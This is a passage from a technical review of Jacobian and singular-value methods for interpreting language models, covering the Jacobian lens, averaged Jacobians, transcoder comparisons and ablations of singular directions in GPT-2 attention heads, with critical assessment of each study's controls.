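Testing a model with random weights would help show how much of the low rank comes from the architecture. Shuffling the prompt's words would show whether "highway" and "exit" depend on the sentence or just on the presence of "bridge" and "out". Golden reports neither control, so it is unclear how much the ranks or the themes depend on what the model has learned about the sentence.

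### Comparing Llama and Qwen

Golden also used the 100 phrases to compare the write directions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B, and counted how many phrases showed each of four patterns:

- In 21 phrases, the strongest direction in both models listed common words that could come next. For "To see", both lists included "the", "a" and "what" or "how".
- In 14 phrases, Llama's weaker directions listed abstract words where Qwen's were more concrete. For "Will break", Llama's included "confidentiality" and "promises", and Qwen's included "ties", "neck" and "dance".
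- In 38 phrases, Qwen's weaker directions included related words in other languages. For "The broken", they included the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window.
- In 33 phrases, one of Qwen's weaker directions listed mostly word fragments, such as "ection", "ing" and "eer" for "While walking".

Golden judged these patterns by inspection and gave no rule for deciding whether a phrase fits. Some of the judgements are hard to follow. The 14 strong contrasts between abstract and concrete words include "To complete", where Llama has "projects" and "tasks" and Qwen has "orders" and "assignment", and "To create", where Llama has "customized" and "empowering" and Qwen has "custom" and "interactive". Someone who didn't know which model produced which list might well assign them the other way round.

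The counts also overlap, since they add up to 106 and "To begin" is an example of the first, second and fourth patterns. The counts are low for the claims based on them. Golden describes the common words in the strongest direction as a strategy that both models share, but counts it in only 21 phrases. Golden also says non-English words appear in nearly every Qwen example, but counts only 38 phrases as clear cases.

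Golden calls the third pattern multilingual reasoning. For "The fresh bread smelled", one of Qwen's directions decodes to several Chinese words for smells and fragrance, along with "smell" and "smells". But token vectors cluster by meaning and Qwen's vocabulary has many Chinese tokens, so a direction near the vector for "smell" could produce the same list even if the model did no reasoning in Chinese. Comparing the list with the nearest neighbours of "smell" in the unembedding matrix would show whether the Jacobian adds any information.

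Much the same fragments recur across prompts. The lists for "While walking" and "The deep water" both contain "e", "eer" and "ection", and the list for "To begin" also starts with "e". In the Marin prompt, Qwen's third direction for the final "the" includes "e", "cion" and "ted" at layer 25. Golden interprets such directions as a way of building words. That is plausible after "walking" but less so after "the", where a suffix can't come next. The repetition suggests that Qwen may have one such direction that appears for many inputs, whatever its function. But similar lists can come from rather different vectors, so confirming this would require measuring the angles between them.

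### Layer Jacobians across depth and tokens

In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) measured such alignment directly in more than 30 language models. They computed an ordinary Jacobian for each layer and each pair of tokens, leaving out the identity term so that each matrix describes only what the layer adds to the residual stream.

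To compare two layers, they take the K strongest singular pairs of one layer's Jacobian, feed the read directions into the other layer's Jacobian, J, and measure the result along the first layer's write directions. In symbols, this is

A = U′ᵀ · J · V′

where the columns of V′ and U′ are the first layer's read and write directions. If the two layers have the same singular pairs in the same order, each read direction produces only its own write direction, and A is a diagonal matrix containing J's singular values.

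For the prompt "What is the capital of France? The capital is", Aubry and colleagues compared layers 9 to 16 at the final token. In trained models, the matrix A had a clear diagonal and small values elsewhere. In untrained models, it had this pattern only when a layer was compared with itself. In trained models, the Jacobians for each token's effect on itself were also strongly aligned across different tokens of the same prompt. For the Jacobians of one token's effect on a later token, alignment was weaker for some pairs of tokens than for others.

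This is better evidence than Golden's that training shapes the singular directions, because it includes the untrained models. It also shows that a layer's strongest directions aren't entirely specific to one token. But Aubry and colleagues didn't decode the directions, so we don't know whether the directions correspond to anything a person could name. Some of the alignment could arise without any shared concept if every layer responds strongly to the same few coordinates of the residual stream.

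The alignment may also help explain Golden's low stable ranks. If successive layers stretch the same directions, the differences between strong and weak directions grow with every layer, as in the example with a factor of 1.2. Aubry and colleagues use a similar calculation to explain why the residual stream grows roughly exponentially in most trained models. If all layers have the same singular pairs, and each read direction equals its write direction, a component with singular value s grows by a factor of 1 + s at each layer. This argument doesn't necessarily apply to Golden's results, which come from detached Jacobians, and real layers only partly satisfy its assumptions.

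Aubry and colleagues also summarize the alignment in a score:

c = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K)

Here S is the diagonal matrix of J's K largest singular values s₁ to s_K, and ‖A − S‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A − S. Perfect alignment scores 1. In Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters, the score started low and rose throughout training, and alignment became strongest between neighbouring layers. Across language models, the score also correlated with results on a set of six standard benchmarks, with an R² of 0.8. Benchmark results were less strongly related to parameter count, number of layers or embedding dimension.

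The score c can be high even when two layers have completely unrelated directions. In that case A is close to zero, but c depends on the singular values. It is close to 0 when one singular value is much larger than the rest, and 1 − 1/√K when all K values are equal, which is 0.68 for K = 10 and 0.95 for K = 400. A model can therefore score higher just because its singular values are more even.

This matters for the correlation with benchmarks, where K was a tenth of the embedding dimension and so was in the hundreds for many models. The correlation could mean that better models have more closely aligned layers, more even singular values, or both. A baseline score for random directions with the same singular values would separate the two explanations. The plots of A don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of alignment than the score.

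### Singular pairs instead of a transcoder

The Jacobian of a single MLP at a single token is simpler than that of a whole layer. It is already a sum with one term per neuron, and an SVD rewrites this sum with orthogonal directions.

Researchers more often replace the MLP with a transcoder, a wider MLP trained to give the same output with only a few hidden units active at once. Each hidden unit is a candidate feature and contributes one term to the transcoder's Jacobian.

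For any given number of terms, the strongest singular pairs give the closest possible match to the MLP's Jacobian at a single token, so no transcoder can do better there. But the singular pairs can change at every token. A transcoder feature keeps the same read and write directions on every input, so a researcher can collect text that activates it and use those examples to name it. To use singular pairs instead, a researcher would first have to match them across tokens.

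*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measures how well a transcoder's Jacobian matches the MLP's by taking the cosine between the two matrices, each flattened into a vector. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was only about 0.3.

How poor this is depends on the MLP's singular values. The highest cosine k terms can reach is the square root of the k largest singular values' share of the sum of squares. If the 64 largest account for half of that sum, 64 terms could reach 0.71. If the MLP has 2,500 equal singular values, 64 terms could reach only 0.16.

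Nearly all of the match came from what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features. These are transcoder features whose read and write directions both lie close to those of a single neuron in the original MLP. These features alone matched the Jacobian as well as the full transcoder did, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. In late layers, keeping only the most active neurons of the original MLP, which requires no training, did as well or better.

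Neuron features were also more likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random initialization. In a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared. This is close to the number of neuron directions in the original MLP, which is 20,480 counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test singular pairs as features, but these results are relevant to them too. If neurons are the right units, the SVD would recover a neuron that dominates the Jacobian at some token but mix neurons that contribute about equally. Some of the readable directions in Golden's lists might then each describe one very active neuron.

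Neurons may not be the right units, though. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. They aren't sure whether the model itself represents these phrases as features. They compared only Jacobians, which describe small changes, and didn't check whether the transcoder and the MLP respond similarly to larger interventions.

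The method in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also learns fixed units but stays closer to the Jacobian. It trains one sparse autoencoder on the MLP's input and another on its output. An added term in the training objective favours a sparse Jacobian between the two sets of features, so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. A transcoder, by contrast, makes the hidden layer sparse and leaves the input and output dense.

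The SVD is the extreme case of this sparsity. The Jacobian is diagonal in the singular directions, so each write direction depends on exactly one read direction. But the SVD chooses new directions for every input, and they have to be orthogonal. A Jacobian sparse autoencoder allows a few connections per feature, but its features stay the same across inputs and need not be orthogonal.

Anthropic researchers proposed another method, sparse mixtures of linear transforms, in 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread. It replaces the MLP with a set of learned matrices and, for each input, adds up the outputs of the few that are active. Each matrix can map many directions at once, whereas a transcoder feature writes along a single direction.

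The researchers report that this method replaces MLPs more faithfully than transcoders do, with less computation. They find that the conditions that activate a matrix are about as interpretable as transcoder features. The matrices describe only how the MLP turns one representation into another, so the researchers intend them to be used with a method that finds features, such as a sparse autoencoder. One could also apply the SVD to each matrix. Its singular directions would be the same for every prompt, though the matrix would affect the output only on inputs that activate it.

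## Studies that average Jacobians over many inputs

Averaging Jacobians over many prompts also gives directions that stay the same for every input, without training a replacement for the model's layers. The averaged Jacobian gives the mean effect, across prompts, of a small change along a direction. Because effects that differ between prompts tend to cancel, the average helps distinguish directions that have a consistent effect from those that matter only for one prompt.

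### What survives the average

If the effects on N prompts have equal lengths but point in random directions, their mean is shorter by a factor of about √N. Averaging over a thousand prompts shrinks such effects to about a thirtieth of their size but leaves an effect shared by all the prompts unchanged. A direction with a large singular value in the average Jacobian is therefore a reasonable candidate for something general to the model.

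The reverse inference is weaker because a model may read the same direction on every prompt but write something different each time. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt that declares an "opposite day", which changes how the model should process everything else. Averaging JᵀJ instead of J would keep a read direction whose effects cancel. For example, the Jacobians uvᵀ and −uvᵀ average to zero, but JᵀJ is vvᵀ for both. However, JᵀJ does not contain the write directions.

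Averaging can even hide directions that every prompt shares. The diagonal matrices with entries (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have singular directions along the axes, but their mean is 2 times the identity, for which any two perpendicular directions are equally valid. Ostrow and colleagues prove a general version for matrices that all have the same read and write directions and the same exponentially falling singular values, but with the values randomly assigned to the pairs of directions. As the number of matrices grows, all the singular values of the mean approach the same number, so averaging removes the clear ranking of directions that each matrix has.

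### The Jacobian lens

The best-known averaged Jacobian is the one in the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. For layer ℓ, it is

J_ℓ = the mean of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions t and t′, with t′ ≥ t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. Because t′ can be later than t, the matrix measures what a nudge makes the model more likely to say from then on, and not just in the next token. The usual way to compute it is to run derivatives backwards from one coordinate of the final residual stream at a time. Each backward pass gives one row of the matrix for every layer, so a model with 1,024 dimensions needs 1,024 passes per prompt.

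For each token in the vocabulary, the lens has one direction at layer ℓ, J_ℓᵀ·w, where w is the token's unembedding vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that this formula is linear in the Jacobian, so a token's direction under the average Jacobian is the average of its directions in the individual contexts. Singular vectors of the average Jacobian are not generally averages of the singular vectors from each context. To first order, a small step in a token's averaged direction raises its score more, on average, than an equal step in any other direction.

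*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" ranked first at layers 22 to 24, followed by body parts such as "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. The word is neither in the prompt nor a likely next word, so the Jacobian lens seems to have detected an intermediate step.

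Gurnee and colleagues tested such readouts by intervention, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model had silently chosen a sport and the lens showed "Soccer", they replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction with one along the "Rugby" direction, and the model then named rugby. This is partly expected, because the directions are derived from effects on output tokens. In a stronger test, they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the same way while the model answered a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The answer changed from 8 to 6, although neither swapped word was itself the answer.

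They also split each of the model's own concept vectors into a sum of 16 token directions with nonnegative weights and a remainder. The sum typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely outputs in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5 percent of trials, and swapping the token directions themselves did so in 88 percent.

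In the middle layers, about 25 token directions are typically active in the residual stream at once. Together they explain at most 10 percent more of the activation variance than the same number of random directions, so principal component analysis of the activations could easily miss them.

The noisy readouts in the first third of the layers could come from the lens or from the model itself. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions and followed the activations without using the lens. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the blend changed, but from about 38 percent of the way through the model, it snapped to one of the two. The model does therefore change at roughly the depth where the lens starts to work, though the lens could also be missing content in earlier layers.

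Freezing attention patterns, using fewer prompts or leaving out later positions gave qualitatively similar results. However, a public review of the work noted that single-position variants beat the logit lens only slightly in quantitative tests, which suggests that including later positions matters.

Multiplying Golden's detached Jacobian for a prompt by that prompt's embeddings gives exactly the model's output. The mean of many detached Jacobians wouldn't do this, so an analyst has to choose between an exact map of one forward pass and an approximate map of many.

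### Token directions are mixtures of singular vectors

The success of the lens says little about singular vectors, because its token directions are not singular vectors of J_ℓ. Ostrow and colleagues write the relation out. If J_ℓ has read directions vᵢ, write directions uᵢ and singular values σᵢ, the direction for a token with unembedding vector w is

J_ℓᵀ·w = σ₁(u₁ · w)v₁ + σ₂(u₂ · w)v₂ + σ₃(u₃ · w)v₃ + …

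Each read direction counts in proportion to its singular value and to how well its write direction matches the token.

Suppose there are two pairs of singular vectors, with singular values 3 and 1, and two tokens whose unembedding vectors are u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂. The token directions are then 3v₁ + v₂ and 3v₁ − v₂. The unembedding vectors are perpendicular, but the token directions are only 37 degrees apart because v₁, the stronger read direction, is the larger component of both. If both tokens name concepts that the model uses, v₁ is a blend of the two and v₂ is their difference. Token directions don't have to be orthogonal and can outnumber the dimensions of the stream, so the lens avoids the SVD's orthogonality limit.

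If averaging produced the flat spectrum in Ostrow and colleagues' proof, the singular vectors would be arbitrary, but the token directions would still be well defined. The lens would rotate the unembedding vectors into the coordinates of the earlier layer.

Gurnee and colleagues measured what fraction of the residual stream's dimensions is needed to capture a given share of the variance among token directions. This is similar to a singular value spectrum, though their main results don't include decoded singular vectors. The fraction is small in early layers, rises sharply where the readouts become meaningful, and rises again near the output, where J_ℓ approaches the identity matrix. In the middle layers, the token directions spread over most of the residual stream, so a short list of the strongest singular vectors would leave out much of what the lens can decode there.

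### Averages of real Jacobians

Ostrow and colleagues tested whether averaging changes the decomposition in real models. For each of four language models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Qwen 3 14B), they computed 768 Jacobians, one at each of eight positions in 96 texts. The texts included Wikipedia articles in six languages, code, poems and recipes. Each Jacobian describes how the residual stream in the middle of the model affects the final layer one token later.

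The researchers compared the 100 largest singular values of the individual Jacobians with those of the mean Jacobian. They also compared the spaces spanned by the 100 strongest read and write directions. In two-dimensional plots of these comparisons, the mean differs visibly from the individual Jacobians, so its singular vectors may not describe a typical prompt.

The plots don't show how many directions survive averaging. If the mean kept 20 directions that all the prompts share and lost 80 others, it would also look unlike any single Jacobian, yet those 20 would be the directions an analyst wants. The test also differs from the lens, which includes the effect of a position on itself. Each of the lens's Jacobians therefore contains the identity matrix, which is the same for every prompt. An average of Jacobians for the next token only has no such common part, so it may differ more from the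 Jacobians in it than the lens matrix would.

### Strength and consistency

A more informative approach is to ask why a given direction has a large singular value in the average. For a read direction v of length one, Ostrow and colleagues define three quantities:

- The magnitude a(v) is the average length of the response to a nudge along v, over all contexts and all later positions.
- The lag coherence is the average length of the response after averaging over later positions within each context, divided by a(v). It is 1 if all later positions respond in the same way and lower if their responses partly cancel.
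- The context coherence is the length of the response after averaging over contexts too, divided by the average length within contexts. It is 1 if all contexts respond in the same way.

Multiplying the three gives the length of the averaged Jacobian times v, because the denominators cancel. The largest singular value is therefore

σ₁ = the maximum over v of magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

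and each later singular value is the maximum of the same product over directions perpendicular to the earlier ones.

Suppose a nudge produces the responses (2, 0) and (0, 2) at the next two positions in one context, and (2, 0) and (0, −2) in another. Every response has length 2, so the magnitude is 2. The averages within the contexts are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both of length 1.41, so the lag coherence is 1.41/2 = 0.71. The average of those two is (1, 0), which has length 1, so the context coherence is 1/1.41 = 0.71. Multiplying the magnitude by both coherences gives 1, the length of the overall average.

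Context coherence comes close to measuring how input-specific a direction is, whereas the singular value mixes coherence with magnitude. A direction with a magnitude of 10 and a context coherence of 0.1 has the same singular value as one with a magnitude of 1 and perfect coherence, even though the first direction's effects are larger and mostly inconsistent across inputs. An analyst looking for directions that aren't specific to particular inputs should therefore report each direction's context coherence as well as its singular value. Ostrow and colleagues did this for toy models but not for the four language models.

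The formula holds for any collection of matrices, so it makes no prediction about transformers by itself. It does show that a direction's singular value need not be related to how much the activations vary along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove this with two directions. The response to the first is always the same, while the response to the second changes sign with the context and with each later token. Averaging therefore cancels the response to the second but not the first, and the activations can vary along the first by any amount without changing any Jacobian. The small share of variance that Gurnee and colleagues measured is consistent with this result, but a large share would have been too.

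Ostrow and colleagues also use lag coherence to explain why "orange" and "lemon" appear in the lens when someone tells Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. They say the concept is present and coherent at every position. However, lag coherence describes how later positions respond to a nudge at one position. Those responses could cancel even if the concept is present throughout the text, so the explanation needs a further step.

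### Toy transformers with known variables

The theory makes predictions if one knows a model's variables, so Ostrow and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences in which three hidden variables each move around a ring. At every step, a variable either moves by a fixed number of places, plus or minus one, or jumps to a random place. On average, one token in five reveals the variables' positions, and the rest are blank. To predict the next token, the transformer must store the last revealed positions and update them. The models had two layers and a residual stream of 128 dimensions.

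Three sets of experiments each changed one factor in the formula:

| What differs between the variables | Factor it changes | Values for the three variables |
|---|---|---|
| How rarely they jump at random | Magnitude | 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 |
| How far they move at each step | Lag coherence | 1, 0.35, 0.24 |
| How often a key in the preceding token flips the revealed value | Context coherence | 0, 0.75, 1 |

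The values come from the optimal predictor for each task. Ostrow and colleagues could work out this predictor's averaged Jacobian by hand. They predict that the singular vectors of the transformer's averaged Jacobian match the three variables in order of the factor that differs.

Each set had eight training runs. In the magnitude experiments, the order matched the prediction in every run, for both read and write directions. In the lag experiments, it matched in every run at the first of the two layers tested and in all but one at the second. Guessing would give the right order of three variables one time in six. The context experiments also followed the predicted order, but with more noise, and several of their singular vectors matched other things, such as the key itself or whether the current token was a blank.

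The context coherences were also less spread out in the transformers than in the optimal predictor. The variable with a predicted coherence of zero was much more coherent than predicted, and the more coherent variables were less so. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to process information the same way across contexts. If language models do this too, averaging their Jacobians would lose less information than one might expect.

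Another test used two variables, one of them stationary, to check a prediction of how persistent the stationary one must be to overtake the other in the ranking. Across 220 trained transformers, it overtook the other at a persistence within about 0.07 of the predicted value.

These are the clearest cases in which singular vectors of an averaged Jacobian match known variables. But the task suits the SVD, because the variables are independent of one another, are few compared with the 128 dimensions, and have clearly different strengths set by the experimenters. A position on a ring of eight takes two coordinates, and under the theory, both have the same singular value. The SVD therefore determines a plane for each variable rather than two particular directions, so Ostrow and colleagues measured how much of each singular vector lay in the right plane.

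They also propose a modified lens that multiplies the response at each later position by a rotating factor before averaging. This can select responses that change quickly from token to token, which an ordinary average removes. In one toy transformer, different rotation speeds brought out the variables that changed at those speeds. In a language model, this might separate grammar, which changes with every word, from topic, which lasts longer.

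### The average as a least-squares fit

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a different account of what the average means. Let h be the residual stream at some layer and y the average of the final residual streams at the same position and later ones. One can fit the best straight-line prediction of y from h by least squares, which gives the slope matrix

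W = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

If h follows a Gaussian distribution and y is a smooth function of h, a theorem by Stein shows that W equals the average Jacobian. The singular vectors of the average Jacobian would then describe the best single linear approximation of the later layers.

Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, since a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The effect can be large even in one dimension. For example, the function h³ has the derivative 3h². If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If h is instead almost always very close to 0, but about 10 or −10 one time in a hundred, the variance is still about 1 and the average derivative is still about 3, but the slope is about 100 because the rare large values determine the fit.

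Yan and colleagues anticipated this problem and derived a formula for the gap between the two matrices. In Qwen 3 8B, they found that both this gap and the error from approximating a nonlinear function as linear shrink as the layer gets closer to the output. They use this to explain why the lens fails in early layers. But their total error is hard to interpret because it adds two different kinds of quantity, a squared error in the output and the squared entries of a difference between matrices.

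Even with Gaussian activations, the average Jacobian can differ from a least-squares fit, because the final residual stream depends on all the earlier positions. The Jacobian for one position holds the others fixed, while the fit lets them vary with it. If a word at position 5 usually comes with a related word at position 3, and only the word at position 3 affects the output, the Jacobian for position 5 is zero but the fitted slope isn't. The two matrices agree only if the fit includes the other positions. This difference may be an advantage of the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, which trains a linear map for each layer to match the model's final predictions, tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

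Yan and colleagues also measured how much each pair of positions contributes to the average, using the squared size of its Jacobian. A small fraction of the pairs accounted for most of the total. In many of these pairs, a position affected itself or a close neighbour. Others involved a few special positions that affected many later positions or were affected by many earlier ones.

A strong singular direction of the average Jacobian may come from very large Jacobians at a few positions rather than from a response that most positions share, so the average's singular vectors are not necessarily common to all inputs. Dividing each Jacobian by its size before averaging would reduce this effect.

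Yan and colleagues instead kept only the largest Jacobians. Keeping the top 20 percent of position pairs raised the average number of places where an expected intermediate concept appeared among the lens's ten best tokens from 18.7 to 22.1 across six tasks. Keeping only the top 1 percent lowered it to 16.5. On questions that require two steps of factual recall, filtering didn't help at any level. The smaller Jacobians therefore seem to be only partly noise. The tests used one model and matrices averaged over 200 examples, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

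### A failed replication on GPT-2

A researcher outside Anthropic rebuilt the Jacobian lens for GPT-2 small and medium and found that it did worse than the logit lens. The main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers. Its typical ranks were in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's ranks stayed between 1 and 43. In GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian lens did better at only one of 23 layers, where the two ranks differed by one (220 and 221).

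The Jacobian lens isn't meant to predict the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues also found that it rarely does so in early layers. A second test was fairer because it covered tokens up to five positions ahead. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens typically gave the correct tokens probabilities thousands of times lower than the logit lens did.

The code seems to have been correct. Replacing the Jacobian with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the derivatives matched the effects of small changes to the network. The matrices came from only 30 text sequences, but using 150 hardly changed the results. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each text improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. This fits Yan and colleagues' finding that a few positions can dominate the average, and language models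 often have extremely large activations at the first token. The logit lens still performed far better.

A separate test on GPT-2 medium suggests an explanation based on the singular values. The strongest singular directions of the averaged Jacobian had about ten times the gain of the unchanged residual stream, and they favoured punctuation and grammatical words over content words. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the Jacobian reduced the relative influence of those directions and improved the readouts at every layer. At layer 12, the corrected lens outperformed the logit lens, scoring 0.294 against 0.275.

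Most of that improvement is expected, because the corrected lens turns into the logit lens as the multiple grows and the final normalization removes any difference in overall scale. Only the result at layer 12 suggests that the averaged Jacobian adds anything, and that difference is small and may be based on few samples. The diagnosis is still a useful warning about singular vectors, because the directions that rank highest in this model's average mostly concern function words. The strongest directions of GPT-2's MLP weights were similar in that they sorted tokens by frequency.

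In the same test, the averaged Jacobian of GPT-2 medium had a broad spectrum. Depending on the layer, 562 to 858 of its 1,024 singular directions were needed to account for 90 percent of the variance in the spectrum. A handful of directions would miss most of this Jacobian. These figures aren't directly comparable with Golden's stable ranks close to 1 for the first token, which came from other models and from maps that start at the embeddings.

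GPT-2 may be an unfavourable case. Earlier work found that the logit lens does unusually well on it, which leaves less for a Jacobian to correct. Gurnee and colleagues worked with much larger models, and Gemma 3 4B gave a sensible readout on the spider prompt. Neither GPT-2 test shows at what size or in what kind of model the Jacobian lens begins to help.

### Averages for single layers and single relations

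Two earlier lines of work averaged derivatives over a narrower range of layers or inputs. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq et al., 2024) uses the Jacobians between neighbouring layers to choose new axes for a network's activations. The method drops directions that hardly vary or hardly affect the next layer, then aligns the remaining axes with singular vectors computed from the Jacobians over a whole dataset. Because it averages JᵀJ rather than J, a read direction's effects don't cancel out when they change sign between inputs.

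On a small network trained to do modular addition and on an image classifier, the new axes had sparser connections between layers than those from principal component analysis. On language models, they didn't substantially improve sparsity or interpretability. Since the method avoids cancellation, a more likely reason is that it finds at most one axis per dimension, which is too few if a language model stores many more features than it has dimensions.

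Hernandez and colleagues computed a separate linear map for each relation between a subject and an object by averaging the Jacobians from only a few examples of that relation. As Gurnee and colleagues describe it, the map for playing an instrument turns the model's representation of "Miles Davis" into one for "trumpet". Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested a version without the constant term that Hernandez and colleagues had added. For relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, multiplying the subject's representation by the map's matrix gave the same answer as the model about 90 percent of the time.

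That is far better than one would expect if derivatives varied freely from input to input. It also suggests averaging Jacobians over prompts that share a relation, as a middle course between using a single prompt and averaging over a general corpus. A direction whose effects cancel out over all text may still have a consistent effect within one relation. For example, a direction for plural endings might matter only when the prompt asks for a plural. The singular vectors of a relation's map would then be specific to a kind of task, but not to any one input.

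## Experiments that remove or add singular directions

The tokens nearest to a direction show which words it resembles, but not whether the model uses it. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) gives an example from GPT-2 small. The strongest write direction of one attention head in the last layer decodes to "herself", "Her", "her", "hers" and "She". Its singular value is 22.07, more than twice that of any other pronoun direction the paper lists. The head reads almost the same amount of the matching read direction in sentences about men and about women (0.755 and 0.774 on average), so this pair of directions can't help the model choose between "he" and "she", even though the weights alone suggest it would.

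The opposite also happens, as with the QK directions that drive a head's attention without decoding to a theme.

Removing a direction from the model, or adding more of it, tests its role more directly. The result means little unless doing the same with other directions of equal size has a smaller effect. It is more convincing if researchers didn't use the test task to choose the direction. Where they intervene also matters. If a direction decodes to "she", adding it to the final residual stream raises the score of "she" almost automatically, because the decoding already measured that effect.

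### Removing one direction at a time

The 2022 study that decoded GPT-2 medium's weights also removed single directions. It removed a pair of singular vectors u and v from a matrix W by subtracting their term of the decomposition, leaving W − σuvᵀ. The test used a head in layer 22 of 24 that has a direction for fire, and a prompt that strongly called for the word "fire". Removing the fire direction lowered the probability of "fire" much more than removing the head's other directions did. Removing the direction for ice raised that probability.

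Most of this follows from the token lists. If later layers don't react and we ignore the final normalization, removing the pair lowers the score of a token with unembedding vector w by

σ(v · x)(u · w)

where x is the head's attention-weighted input. The token list already shows that u · w is large for "fire". The experiment adds that v · x was positive on this prompt, and that the last layers didn't cancel the effect.

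The researchers compared the direction with other singular directions of the same head, which have different singular values, not with random directions of equal size. They chose the direction by its token list and then picked a prompt to suit it, so the test doesn't show how often the direction matters in ordinary text.

Removing a direction from one head or MLP rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. The researchers attributed this to redundancy, since many layers seem to do similar processing. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that a direction is unimportant. A reader asked what would happen if they removed every readable direction, or every unreadable one. The researchers hadn't tried it, and one of them suspected that it would damage the model too much. Removing equal numbers of each would at least show whether readable directions matter more.

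### Channels between attention heads

Most later experiments use a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified the heads of GPT-2 small that do this. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and inhibition heads pass this information to mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

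Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the directions that carry these messages. They started from a score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed for how strongly one matrix feeds another. If W₁ is the earlier head's OV matrix and W₂ the later head's matrix, the score is

‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (If W₂ is a QK matrix that reads the message as a query, one uses its transpose.) This was too noisy to be useful. Heads that were known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs of heads.

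Merullo and colleagues then split W₁ into its 64 singular pairs and scored each separately. For a single pair, the singular value cancels and the score becomes ‖W₂u‖/‖W₂‖, which measures how strongly the later head responds to the write direction u. One pair in head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) scored five standard deviations above that head's average when they paired it with mover head 9.9. The other inhibition heads also had dominant pairs, and a duplicate-token head had two. With this method, they didn't find a similar channel between heads that mark the previous token and the later heads whose attention depends on this mark.

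Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that preprocessing the weights, for instance by merging normalization into them, can change the score substantially. Splitting W₁ also removes only half of the score's bias towards strong directions, because the singular values of W₂ still affect the score.

To test the channels, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero and measured how much more the mover head attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring pair of an inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7 to 14 percent, but had little effect for head 7.3. These changes are modest, but each came from removing one of 64 directions in one of four inhibition heads.

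The next experiment replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a multiple of its dominant write direction, on 200 prompts split evenly between those with the correct name first and those with it second. For head 8.10, a positive multiple made the mover head avoid one name position and a negative multiple made it avoid the other, regardless of which name was correct. The direction therefore encodes whether a name comes first or second rather than the name itself, which a list of the tokens nearest to it would probably not have shown.

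This experiment has the best control in this section. Neither the other singular directions nor the directions of random heads had the same effect. All write directions have length one, so equal multiples of them are the same size. The directions came from the weights, although the choice of heads came from earlier work on the same task.

Attention is only an intermediate step, so Merullo and colleagues also tested the model's answer. They copied the values along the inhibition channel from a nearly identical prompt with a different answer. On average, this removed 97.5 percent of the model's preference for the correct name, and in 35 percent of cases the model switched to the other name. A vector that earlier researchers had optimized for this purpose achieved 111.5 percent and 45.1 percent, while a baseline from the same work achieved −8 percent and 0 percent. The singular directions came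 fairly close to the optimized vector without any training. (Those earlier researchers had also warned that changing a subspace can activate a route that the model doesn't normally use. Merullo and colleagues ran this comparison partly to answer that concern.)

### Tracing a message back to its source

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, worked backwards from a head's attention to the earlier heads that caused it. The difficulty is that most earlier heads write at least something into the 64 dimensions that a given head reads. Franco and Crovella therefore split each attention score in GPT-2 small into one term per singular pair of the QK matrix. They treated the largest set of terms with a sum of zero or less as noise and kept the rest, which was usually 20 terms or fewer and often just two or three. (As with the similar counts by Franco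 and colleagues, terms that cancel can make this number too low.)

An earlier head that adds the vector o to the attending token then contributes

Σ √σ_k (u_k · o)

where the sum runs over the pairs they kept. For the token that receives attention, v_k replaces u_k. The square root splits each pair's strength equally between the two tokens.

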